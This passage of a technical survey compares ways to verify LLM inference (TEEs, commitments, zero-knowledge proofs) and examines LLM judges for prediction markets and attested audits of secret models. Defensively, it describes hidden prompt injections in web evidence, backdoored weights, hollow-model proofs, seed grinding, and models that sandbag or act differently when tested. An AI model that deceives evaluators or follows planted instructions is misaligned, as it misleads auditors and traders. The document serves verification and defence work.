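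A version that needs less computation runs the model once and gives others time to object. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual waiting period at seven days. A false answer stands if nobody checks it during that time. When cheating is rare, people have little reason to check, since they would almost never find anything.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses voting for networks in which strangers run models for one another. A randomly chosen committee processes the finished answer in one prefill pass and compares a few intermediate values with the provider's. Members must commit to their values before they see anyone else's, so they can't copy. Nodes can't tell whether a job is an ordinary request or a check. The comparison tolerates rounding differences, so the protocol works across different GPUs, but there is no exact first difference for a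 referee to examine.

An early version of VeriLLM assumed that one verifier was honest. The January 2026 version makes the considerably stronger assumption that a majority of the whole network is honest. Even then, if 30% of the network is dishonest, a random committee of five will have a dishonest majority 16% of the time. The losing side can therefore appeal once to a new committee. Wang and colleagues use game theory to argue that the possibility of an appeal is enough to make honest voting the best strategy.

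They also claim that checking takes about 1% of the work of inference. Their formula is the prompt's share of all tokens, which is 1% only if the answer is 99 times as long as the prompt. It's not clear why the work should follow this formula, since the checker has to process the answer too. In earlier tests, prefill was 3 to 10 times as fast as generation, which suggests that checking a long answer takes 10–33% of the work of generating it.

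*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) divides the work between two servers that may cheat but must not collude. Neither server learns the prompt, and the customer checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the customer needs 179 MB of storage instead of 140 GB. This would suit a customer who wants privacy as well as verification and can find two independent providers.

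### Pairing a TEE with challenges

Chan and colleagues combine a TEE with challenges. The customer accepts a signed answer immediately, but anyone can re-run the model and dispute it, and the provider must produce a zero-knowledge proof for a small random share of answers. A provider with a stolen key could still forge signatures, but it would risk losing a deposit. If a false answer gains the provider G, somebody detects it with probability P, and the provider then loses L, cheating doesn't pay as long as

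(1 − P)·G < P·L

If only 1% of false answers are detected, the deposit has to be more than 99 times the gain.

The idea is sound, but the paper's estimate of the overhead is not convincing. It claims 99% of normal throughput with proofs for 1% of answers, but also says that such proofs take far more than 1,000 times as long as inference. Even at 1,000 times, proving 1% of answers would add ten times the original work. The results come from simulations by employees of DGrid AI, a company that sells decentralised inference. In the paper's design, the signed data covers only the question, the answer and a nonce, so the measured program has to check the weights itself.

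### Recording the run and opening parts of it

With an open-weight model, the customer can check parts of a run without a second party or a GPU. The provider commits to its intermediate results when it answers, and later reveals the ones the customer asks for. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, combines this with Freivalds' test:

1. The customer downloads the public weights, checks their root hash and picks a secret vector r for each kind of weight matrix W. They compute rᵀW once and keep it.
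2. The provider serves the model on ordinary GPUs, records intermediate values and sends a commitment to them with the answer.
3. The customer names some tokens and layers, and the provider opens the corresponding values.
4. For a step in which the model should have computed y = Wx, the customer checks that r·y = (rᵀW)·x. They recompute the simpler steps directly.

Recording the values slows generation by 12–14%. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes about 1.3 milliseconds per token on a CPU, and a full audit takes about 10 milliseconds. Checking a 500-token answer would therefore take about 0.65 seconds with a routine audit or 5 seconds with a full one. If the provider falsified one of the 80 layers, a routine audit of ten random layers would include it only 12.5% of the time, so a customer who cares about one particular answer should do the full audit.

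CommitLLM uses models with 8-bit weights and activations, whose matrix products are exact, but attention still involves rounding. In tests on two smaller models, over 99.8% of the recomputed attention values were within one step of the provider's on the 8-bit scale, but the largest differences were eight or nine steps. The check has to tolerate these differences, so a dishonest provider could alter attention values within that tolerance without being detected.

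Only the person who holds the secret vectors can rely on the audit, because anyone who knew them could construct false values that pass. An arbitrator would have to prepare their own vectors and ask the provider to open the record again, so the provider must keep the intermediate values or be able to reproduce them exactly.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller overheads for Llama 2, with 0.97% more time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier. The provider turns its intermediate results into polynomials with several variables and commits to them. The verifier picks the layers that seem most important for the output and asks for the polynomials' values at selected points.

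The scheme that achieves these figures gives a weaker guarantee. The cryptography shows that the opened values are the ones the provider committed to, but not that the model produced them. Detecting false values depends on statistics and on which layers the verifier picks. The scheme also needs a trusted party to generate public parameters from a secret number and then delete the number, because anyone who kept it could forge openings. Part of the paper's comparison with ordinary hash trees is unfair because it uses trees with 64 branches per node. For 16.8 million entries, such a tree needs 252 hashes to prove one entry, while a tree with two branches per node needs 24.

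In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider open values along a few random paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the provider commits to 192 tables of 64 × 4,096 numbers, about 50 million in all. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. The security is again statistical. A few paths can reveal that the whole model was replaced, because that changes values almost everywhere, but they could easily miss a change to a small part of the run.

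### Proving the computation itself

Freivalds' test needs the weights, and *Seal, Then Sample* points out that a commitment alone doesn't let an auditor multiply secret weights by a random vector. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that the committed weights yield the answer without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof later, and its validity doesn't depend on hardware keys.

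Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a large sum without adding it up. Suppose the provider wants to prove that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. It labels them 00, 01, 10 and 11, and uses the polynomial that takes these values:

g(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

1. The provider adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 8 + x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 17.
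2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10. The provider must now prove that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 18.
3. The provider sends g(10, y) = −7 + 32y. The verifier checks that −7 + 25 = 18 and picks another random number, say 4.
4. Only one claim is left, g(10, 4) = 121. The verifier checks it against the commitment to the original numbers.

A provider that claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most at one point, so the random number would almost certainly leave the provider with another false claim to prove. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. Since every entry of a matrix product is a sum, the method covers most of an LLM's computation, and lookup tables handle steps such as the exponential. In practice, the provider derives the random numbers from a hash of its earlier messages, so the verifier doesn't have to send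 them.

The best-known early system for LLMs was zkLLM, from 2024. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that zkLLM proved one inference of a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 KB.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole answers from Qwen2.5-32B on a single RTX PRO 6000. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and 16,384 tokens take 398 seconds. This is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof covers every token, the stopping rule and the random draws. Each proof is 106 to 477 MiB and takes 19 to 56 seconds to check on one CPU core. *Sable* does not yet hide the weights. Each proof reveals a little about them, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely.

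FlashProve, from Anthropic, works on a larger model and hides the weights. Solberg, whose system competes with it, describes proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Each proof is about 18.8 MB. An H100 processes about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens, so a batch takes around three and a half minutes. By default, each proof covers one output token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. This would be enough for a dispute over one "yes" or "no" at temperature zero. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard, but it doesn't check the random draws, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short.

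*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a per-GPU proving time for FlashProve that is 71 to 93 times the prefill time of an ordinary service on eight H100s. Sable's figure of 41 to 50 times isn't directly comparable, because Solberg uses the speed of his own program as the baseline.

### The model has to use whole numbers

Both systems produce proofs for an integer-only version of the model, because exact proofs need arithmetic without ambiguous rounding. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B predicts the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. If disagreements were independent across positions, the two would agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 5% of the time. So if the provider in the example served the 16-bit model on 1 September, a proof made in December would be for a different answer.

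To use such proofs, the provider has to commit to the integer version in March and serve it to customers. With 32 simultaneous requests, Sable's version generates text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit model, and prefill is 2.7 times slower. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher than the 16-bit model's, compared with 0.7% higher for the ordinary 8-bit version. On two newer Qwen models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, a loss many customers would accept.

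A provider can save work by proving only some answers. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider commits to the scores behind every token, which takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, then identifies itself and demands a proof. *Seal, Then Sample* proves randomly chosen pieces of each run, always including the beginning and the end. According to Song, this method still uses an integer version of the model, and its prototype is not zero-knowledge.

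### Proving samples of what really ran

Song's own design, FlashProve-Next, also proves random samples, but of the floating-point computation that the service actually performed. Song, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author, and FlashProve-Next does not come from Anthropic, despite its name. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

The provider first publishes a hiding commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The inference program runs as usual, with small additions that record the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. Afterwards, a separate program commits to this record, and a hash picks the blocks and tokens to prove. For each sampled block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the rounding error allowed for that operation. Errors can't build up from one block to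 the next, because every check starts from the inputs the service used.

As in a random audit of answers, k samples catch a wrong share σ of the computation with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

Because the provider computes the hash itself, it could keep changing its record slightly until the hash picks only honest blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims to keep the chance that any of them succeeds below 2⁻⁴⁰. With σ = 0.5, this takes at least 104 samples, and the design uses 105 in each of three groups.

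With a limit of 0.5, the provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every answer without being caught. Song reasons that common ways of saving money exceed this limit, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes every block wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make proving about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, a provider could change one "no" to "yes" in a long answer, and Song explicitly leaves such small changes out of scope. The design is therefore of little use for checking the disputed answer of 1 September, although it could expose a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model.

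The experiments are at an early stage. Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time. That run used a weaker setting with 153 samples, in which an outside source supplies the random seed. The mathematical argument that this version hides the provider's secrets is still incomplete. The paper's advertised verification time of 10.1 milliseconds is for a small reference circuit, not for the Qwen3-0.6B proof. The same software produced a proof for a 4-billion-weight model, but only in a development setting. Another proof, for a model with 30 billion weights, took 1.49 seconds, but the weights were public.

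Song also reports no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6 per million blocks. With hundreds of samples per answer, the measurement alone can't confirm the goal of at most one failed proof in a million honest answers.

### A valid proof for a hollow model

A proof shows that a set of committed weights produces the answer, but not how good those weights are. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed how a provider could exploit this. The provider declares a large model, fills its architecture with a small model, and commits to the resulting weights. It then serves customers with the small model and can still produce valid proofs for the large one.

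One of their two constructions adds layers that do nothing. A transformer layer, the kind LLMs use, adds its results to its input:

X′ = X + attention(X)·W_O

X″ = X′ + feedforward(X′)·W₂

The simplest way to make such a layer useless is to set W_O and W₂ to zero, so that X″ equals X. A provider could declare 80 layers, make 60 of them useless and generate every answer with the other 20. The second construction makes the model look wider but confines the useful signal to a small part of the added width. Neither construction changes the small model's answers or requires any training.

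The proof system works correctly in this attack, because the declared model does give the same answer. The mistake is to treat a proof as evidence of the model's size or of the work done. Gong and colleagues found this mistake in the glossary of Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, which describes such a certificate as confirming details like model size. They exclude models with public weights, because anyone could find the useless layers. In the example, the attack would fail as soon as a customer compared the provider's root hash with that of Meta's published model.

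### Choosing between the methods

If the provider has confidential GPUs, signing every answer in a TEE adds less work than any method here with a comparable guarantee. The other methods are more useful as a backup. For a single disputed answer from an open-weight model, a full CommitLLM audit or a proof like Sable's takes little computing and doesn't depend on any attestation key. But both require the provider to have served the model in a suitable form from the start, and CommitLLM also requires it to have committed to its intermediate values when it generated the answer.

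| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Extra work for the provider | Largest model shown | Are the weights secret? | What can pass undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on CPU and GPU | The chipmakers, and that nobody has extracted a key | About 1–7% with tuned software, up to 39% without | 397 billion weights | Yes | Answers signed with a stolen key |
| VeriAttn | The CPU's maker, and that nobody has extracted a key or r | Large, because a CPU does the checking | 14 billion | Hidden from customers, but not from the GPU's owner | Forged attestations, and errors small enough to pass as rounding |
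| Verde | At least one honest party, and the referee | At least one more full run, with slower arithmetic | 8 billion (inference) | No, the other parties need them | A false answer on which all parties agree |
| CommitLLM | The verifier's own secret vectors | 12–14% | 70 billion | No | False steps outside the audited sample, and small errors in attention |
| TensorCommitments | Whoever generated the public parameters | About 1% | Llama 2 | No | False values in layers the verifier doesn't pick |
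| Sable | Cryptography | 41–50 times the inference | 32 billion | No, repeated proofs reveal them | Practically nothing, but only for the integer version |
| FlashProve | Cryptography | 71–93 times prefill | 400.7 billion, 16 billion of them per token | Yes | By default, anything outside the one token it checks |
| FlashProve-Next | Cryptography and the stated rounding limits | 450 seconds for one answer from a 0.6-billion-weight model | 4 billion in a development setting, 30 billion with public weights | Intended, but not fully proven | Errors in just under half of the computation or tokens |

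## Fixing an LLM judge before the dispute arises

Prediction markets have more reason than most chat users to check an LLM's answer this thoroughly, because a single "yes" or "no" can decide who receives millions of dollars. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. To settle each contract, someone has to decide whether the event happened.

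Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, leaves this to its staff. Polymarket, a blockchain-based rival, sends disputes to holders of a digital token called UMA, who get votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts reach a vote, but nothing stops people from voting on their own bets. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in more than 300 disputes within a year, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money at stake.

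### Hall's proposal

In January 2026 the political economist Andrew Hall proposed using an LLM as the judge, in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Hall works with the research lab of a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that backs Gensyn, the company behind Verde. The firm has also invested in the prediction market Kalshi, as it mentions in its newsletter, *What happens when markets become computers?*

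Under his proposal, the creator of a contract names the exact version of an LLM, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. The creator commits all of this to a blockchain before trading opens, and traders who dislike the arrangement can stay away. When the contract ends, the model runs with that prompt, and its output determines who gets paid.

Hall argues that a model is neutral because it owns no tokens, can't take a bribe and has no bet on the outcome. It may have biases, but they don't depend on who stands to win. He also argues that the process is transparent because nobody can alter the rules once people have bet.

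Fixed rules don't prevent every bad settlement Hall describes. One contract on when a US government shutdown would end depended on the federal personnel office's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office updated its site a day later, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. An LLM whose prompt named the same website would have reached the same verdict.

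Hall concedes that a model can misread an article, invent a fact or apply the rules inconsistently. Adversaries could plant stories in the sources or, with more effort, poison the training data. If every creator chose a different judge, traders would scatter across contracts that are hard to compare. People would still have to decide which models to trust and what to do about an obviously wrong verdict.

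### A version name is not a commitment to weights

Hall assumes that naming a timestamped model version fixes its weights. For a closed model, the blockchain proves only that the contract contains a certain name. The company that runs the model could serve different weights under that name, and traders would have no root hash to check them against. Gensyn objects to using closed models as judges because their owners can update them silently and outsiders can't reproduce their output.

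The company may also withdraw the version before the contract ends. Someone would then have to pick a replacement after people have placed their bets, which is the sort of discretion Hall wants to remove.

Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* raises another problem. A losing trader could run the same model with the same prompt and get the opposite verdict, leaving no agreed answer to audit against. The article points to EigenAI, a service whose developers claim it gave identical results in all 10,000 test runs on GPUs of the same type. If someone challenges a result, independent verifiers re-run it inside TEEs, which is close to the second form of the scheme.

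Open weights solve the problems of checking and withdrawal, because traders can compute the root hash themselves and keep copies that nobody can recall. But open models are somewhat less capable than closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind. At that lag, an open model fixed as the judge in March would be about ten months behind the newest closed models by September, while a closed model fixed on the same day would be six months behind.

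Using an open-weight judge seems to lose little accuracy on this task. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B were right 82.4% and 81.2% of the time, and a closed OpenAI model was right 82.3% of the time. Kota identifies the closed model as GPT-5 nano in the text but as GPT-4o in the tables. Neither was among the strongest closed models of 2026, so the comparison doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up with the strongest closed ones.

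### What Gensyn has shown

Gensyn's Judge runs a model with the company's reproducible arithmetic, and Verde resolves disagreements between the machines that run it. Gensyn first demonstrated Judge with a game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as the evidence appeared step by step. Early correct bets paid more than late ones. Judge then determined the answer from the complete evidence.

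The first such market settled in September 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *AI-Settled Prediction Market Judge Finalizes With 21,000 Participants and 240,000+ Bets* (2025), which relays Gensyn's own figures. The numbers in the headline measure participation, not accuracy. The game also supplied the evidence itself, so the judge didn't have to find out what happened, which is the hardest part of a real dispute.

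Delphi, Gensyn's platform for real bets, followed in April 2026. Only part of the platform fits the description its chief executive gave The Block (*a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*, 2026), that the weights are fixed before a market opens and anyone can re-run the judge. Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, published two weeks later, says markets can use either open models in its Reproducible Execution Environment, which produce a re-runnable receipt, or "foundation models", which are fast but don't produce one. Traders who want the guarantee have to check which kind a market uses.

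### Fifty tries at a verdict

Suppose the provider in the example supplies the judge for a contract on whether a new bridge opens to traffic by 31 August, and the answer of 1 September is the verdict. The evidence is slightly unclear, and the committed model answers "yes" in 95% of runs and "no" in 5%. If someone at the provider has bet on "no" and may choose the seed, they can run the model privately until it gives that answer. The chance that at least one of 50 seeds does so is

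1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The record would pass every check, because the committed model really does answer "no" with that prompt and seed.

An LLM judge can give different answers when it decides the same real dispute more than once. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models with web access to decide 259 disputed Polymarket contracts, three times each. DeepSeek V3.1 gave differing answers on 32 contracts, Qwen Max on 10 and GPT-4o on 93. Some of this variation may come from searches that found different pages, but whatever the cause, someone who can choose between runs can pick the answer they prefer.

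The remedy is to derive the seed from a public random number that nobody knows until the rest of the input is fixed. The contract names a randomness beacon, a service that publishes an unpredictable number at set times, and a time after the evidence closes. The seed is then

seed = H(contract, root hash of the evidence, random number)

Anyone can recompute the seed. The evidence must be fixed before the provider sees the random number. Otherwise, the provider could add a blank line to a saved page, get a new seed and try again. Even at temperature zero, where there is no seed to choose, the provider could use small edits to the evidence as extra tries. The contract should also require the same seed after a crash, or a provider could report a crash whenever it disliked the verdict. The beacon that supplies the random number shouldn't depend on one party who can withhold a number, as the last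 participant can in some commit-and-reveal schemes.

This prevents anyone from choosing the verdict but leaves a 5% chance of drawing "no". Taking the majority of five runs, with five seeds derived from the same random number, reduces that to about 0.1%. If the model is evenly split, more runs don't help, so the contract could send the case to people.

### Web pages as part of the input

If a judge is committed on 1 March and searches the web on 1 September, it reads pages that didn't exist when the commitment was made, so the commitment can cover only the rule for finding them. The pages may change afterwards, and nobody can reproduce the search engine's ranking later because the engine is a closed system. Anyone re-running the judge therefore needs a saved copy of everything the model read, or the prompt would be different.

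Kota's experiment shows what such a copy might contain. For each question, the software searched once and saved the query, the time and up to ten sources with their addresses, dates and extracts. Every model received the same packet, and Kota kept it for later runs. For a contract with money at stake, the packet also needs a published hash, and the full pages should be available so traders can check whether the extracts are fair.

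Traders must also be able to trust whoever saved the pages. As with chat transcripts, an ordinary encrypted connection doesn't let its user prove to others what the website sent. A TEE can fetch the pages itself and sign their hashes. The provider could still block the TEE's connection to an inconvenient page, so if a download fails, the settlement should be delayed rather than go ahead with less evidence.

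*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes rewarding traders who submit evidence while the market is open, and using an LLM and deposits to verify it. Both sides could then fill gaps in the evidence, as long as submissions close before the random number appears.

### From commitment to settlement

With these additions, the example runs from March to September as follows.

| When | What happens | Who checks what |
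|---|---|---|
| 1 March, before trading | The market publishes the question, prompt, list of sources, seed rule, manifest and root hash of the weights | Traders read the prompt, compute the root from the public weights and check the dated log entry |
| 1 September, 09:00 | A TEE saves the listed pages and publishes them with their root hash | Traders compare them with the live pages and report omissions by 11:00, when the evidence closes |
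| 12:00 | The beacon publishes its random number | Anyone can compute the five seeds |
| 12:10 | A TEE loads the committed weights, runs the model five times and signs the record with the verdict | Traders check the attestation, the signature and the hashes of the weights, prompt, pages and seeds |
| Until 8 September | The market holds the money | Any trader can ask three organisations, agreed in March, to re-run the record and compare the results |
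| 8 September | The blockchain pays the winners | Anyone can see that the payment follows the verdict |

If the traders report a missing page, the TEE adds it and publishes a new root before the evidence period closes. The market holds the money for a week because blockchain payments are hard to reverse, and a re-run in December would come too late. The re-runs also protect traders against a stolen attestation key. One verdict takes so little computing that the market can use both a signed answer and independent re-runs.

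If everything matches, the traders know that the committed model gives this verdict for this prompt, these pages and these seeds, but they don't yet know whether the bridge opened.

### Planted evidence

A perfectly recorded page can still be false. Hall describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to win. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes a market on the temperature in Paris in April 2026 that relied on a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won over $21,000. The authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps using a hairdryer.

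Using several independent sources makes this harder, but a web page can also contain instructions to the model, such as "treat the bridge as open", in text that human readers never see. The judge may follow them, and a re-run would repeat the mistake.

Public weights and a public prompt make such attacks easier to prepare. An attacker can test hundreds of draft articles on the exact judge and publish the most persuasive one. Drawing the random seed late limits this a little, because the attacker can make the desired verdict more likely but can't tune the article to the seed. Traders can run the same tests, but they have to guess what the attacker will write.

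### Prompts and weights that favour one side

On Delphi, the creator of a market writes the prompt that settles it, keeps a position in it and earns 1.5% of the trading volume if the market settles. Gensyn argues that creators know the question best, and it gives them templates for definitions, sources and difficult cases. But a creator who holds "no" could tell the judge to answer "yes" only if the evidence is conclusive, and the commitment would preserve that instruction just as it would a fair one.

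Traders can at least read the prompt before they bet and, with open weights, try it on invented news reports. The market must publish the prompt in full, because a hash alone would hide any bias until after they had bet. Software may also help find weak wording. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a later study from Hall's group, had an LLM grade the rules of 10,000 contracts for ten kinds of flaw. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, a program trained on the grades picked the disputed one about three times out of four. Vague questions, unclear names and missing sources were the strongest signs of a dispute.

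When Wen and colleagues asked LLMs directly which contracts would end in a dispute, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained program is more promising, but Free Systems notes that its grader may already have had information about some of the disputes.

The weights can favour one side too. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that a particular phrase triggers. A root hash doesn't reveal a backdoor, and re-runs reproduce its effect. Hall considers poisoning the training data an expensive and uncertain attack because the attacker has to act long before the contract exists. A market could much more easily commit to a version it had trained further itself. Traders should therefore prefer the original weights of a publisher with no stake in the market, released before anyone proposed the question.

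An LLM judge can be biased even if nobody has tampered with it. Gensyn points out that models tend to favor confident wording and are more reliable in some languages and subjects than in others. On a platform where anyone can create markets, someone who has found a type of question that the committed model usually gets wrong can create a market on that type of question and bet on the error.

### A verified answer can be wrong

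In Kota's test, Llama-3.3-70B, the same size as the model in the example, got nearly one question in five wrong, while always answering "no" would have gotten 41% wrong. A confidence-weighted vote of the three models was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. Newer models would probably do better, though part of the error comes from poor search results, which a better model can't fully make up for.

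Adding judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases DeepSeek got wrong. The weighted vote reached 83.4% accuracy overall, one percentage point above the best single model. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to 76.1%, because models switched from correct answers to wrong ones when others argued confidently for them.

The best published figures for disputed contracts look higher. In Wen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final decision in 89.6% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88.0% and GPT-4o in 78.4%. These figures measure agreement with UMA's voters, some of whom had bets on the outcome. The researchers also told the models to use only information from before the vote, but an instruction does not reliably stop a model with web access from finding later information. If any models found reports of the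 result, their agreement without those reports would be lower.

Some disputes have no clear right answer. People traded over $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which several news outlets called a suit, and UMA's voters decided it wasn't one. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that many, perhaps most, cases that reach such a vote have no obvious answer that honest voters would converge on. A committed LLM would have settled the question by a known procedure, but nobody could have measured its accuracy.

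Hall replies that a judge has to be predictable rather than perfect, because traders can allow for its errors in the price. This may be fair to the traders, but it makes the price less informative. If an event has probability q and the judge errs at a rate e in both directions, the contract is worth

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With Llama's error rate of 18.8%, a contract on an event with a 95% chance of happening would be worth about 78 cents. Hall complains elsewhere in the essay that under bad settlement rules, prices reflect beliefs about the judge as well as the event, but he accepts some of the same distortion in his own remedy.

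### An appeal above the model

The alternative is to let people correct the verdict. Kota would settle a contract automatically only when all three models agree with high confidence, and would leave the rest to people. The models agreed this way on 47% of the questions, with 97.9% accuracy.

Gensyn would let token holders overturn the LLM, but only with a large majority. In its analysis, Gensyn recommends a threshold of 95% for a judge that is wrong 5% of the time. That makes correct verdicts very hard to overturn, but it also protects wrong ones, because anyone with just over 5% of the votes can block a correction. In one UMA vote, a holder with more than 25% of the tokens forced a false "yes" on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States. A holder with that share could block the correction of any wrong verdict at a threshold above 75%.

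In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine deposit-backed voting with selective review after settlement, and prove that manipulation is unprofitable in their design. A market could use such a process to hear appeals against an LLM judge's decisions, but it would have to fix the appeal rules in March as well. Otherwise the losing side in September could argue about who has the right to decide.

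## Checking models whose weights stay secret

The traders could verify their judge because its weights were public. Suppose instead that the provider fine-tunes its public model and keeps the new weights secret. On 1 March it publishes their root hash, which nobody outside the company can recompute.

A root hash can show only that two models are the same, and even a useless model has a valid one. It is more useful when combined with a test. If a TEE reports the same root during a safety test in April and with a customer's answer in September, the same model was used for both, so the provider can't have given the auditor a safer model and the customer a cheaper one. The TEE can run the test without letting anybody read the weights.

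### A signed test result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a complete version of this idea. The provider wants to hide its weights from the auditor, and the auditor wants to hide its questions from the provider so that the provider can't train the model on them.

1. A TEE starts, creates a key pair and attests the public key.
2. The provider and the auditor each check the attestation. The provider then encrypts the weights so that only the TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with its test program and questions.
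3. The TEE runs the test and computes a single overall score.
4. It signs the score together with hashes of the weights, the program and the questions, and publishes this record in a transparency log.
5. When the provider later serves customers, another TEE fetches the record and hashes the weights it has received. If the hashes differ, it stops. Otherwise it signs each answer.

In simplified notation, the two kinds of record are

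audit = Sign(H(weights), H(test program), H(questions), score)

answer = Sign(H(weights), prompt, answer, score)

The hash H(weights) accompanies both the answer and the test score, so a customer can check that they came from the same model without seeing its weights or the test questions. Someone still has to vouch for the test, because outsiders see only its hash. In this design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions.

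The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE that had no GPU, and tested Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to four bits. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure comes from a run on a CPU without an enclave. At the paper's prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. These figures are a poor guide to what an audit would cost today, because tuned software on a confidential GPU loses only a few percent of its throughput.

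Testing a four-bit copy is a more lasting problem. The design lets a provider test a compressed copy, attest that it came from the original, and serve the full model. Schnabl and colleagues argue that the copy's score is then a valid approximation of the full model's. In their own tests, however, the four-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9%. They attribute the gap to the rounding of the weights and to a difference in how much text the two set-ups could process. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so some of the gap may be chance. Even so, a verifier should ask for a test of the exact version that customers get.

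TikTok has developed a similar open-source tool. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe how the model's owner and a partner agree on a test script, which a TEE runs on the hidden model. The TEE then signs the results, a nonce, and hashes of the model and script. The tool works with a widely used collection of LLM tests, which makes it easier to adopt than a custom protocol. But *ManaTEE* gives no measurements, and its procedure ends when the partner verifies the test result. To extend the procedure to customers, the provider would also need to serve the model from a TEE that reports the same hash.

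### What a good score leaves open

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a model could also behave better in evaluations than in ordinary use. The weights would be identical in both settings, so every hash would match. Secret and varied questions make a test harder to detect, but no attestation can rule out this behaviour.

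The provider could also test the model with a strict system prompt and serve it without one. The audit record should therefore cover the whole manifest, including the chat template and system prompt, and the answer record should refer to the same manifest. The auditor should also count the test runs, because if the model's answers vary, the provider could rerun the test and publish only its best score. The auditor can prevent this because each run needs the auditor's encrypted questions.

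Safety filters have the same weakness. A TEE can attest that a particular filter checked every answer before it left the machine, but the filter may still miss most harmful answers, and a provider that knows how it works can look for wording that gets past it. A customer who reads "attested safety filter" on a website could easily conclude that the answers are safe.

### Proving where a model came from

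*PAL\*M* (2026), by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, including Duddu, who developed the signed answers described earlier, describes a system that can attest how a model was made as well as how it behaves in tests. Software inside a TEE performs an operation on a model or dataset and signs hashes of all inputs and outputs. The operation can be training, fine-tuning, quantization, testing, or generating a single answer or a whole conversation.

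Verifiers can link these proofs. One proof could show that fine-tuning weights with hash A on a dataset with hash D produced the provider's secret weights, which have hash B. Another could show that the secret weights achieved a certain score, and a third that they produced the disputed answer. If A is the hash of Meta's published model, the customer learns the origin of the secret one. But if the original weights and the dataset are also secret, the proofs only connect unknown files to each other. The chain has to reach something an outsider knows, such as a public model or a dataset whose publisher vouches for the hash.

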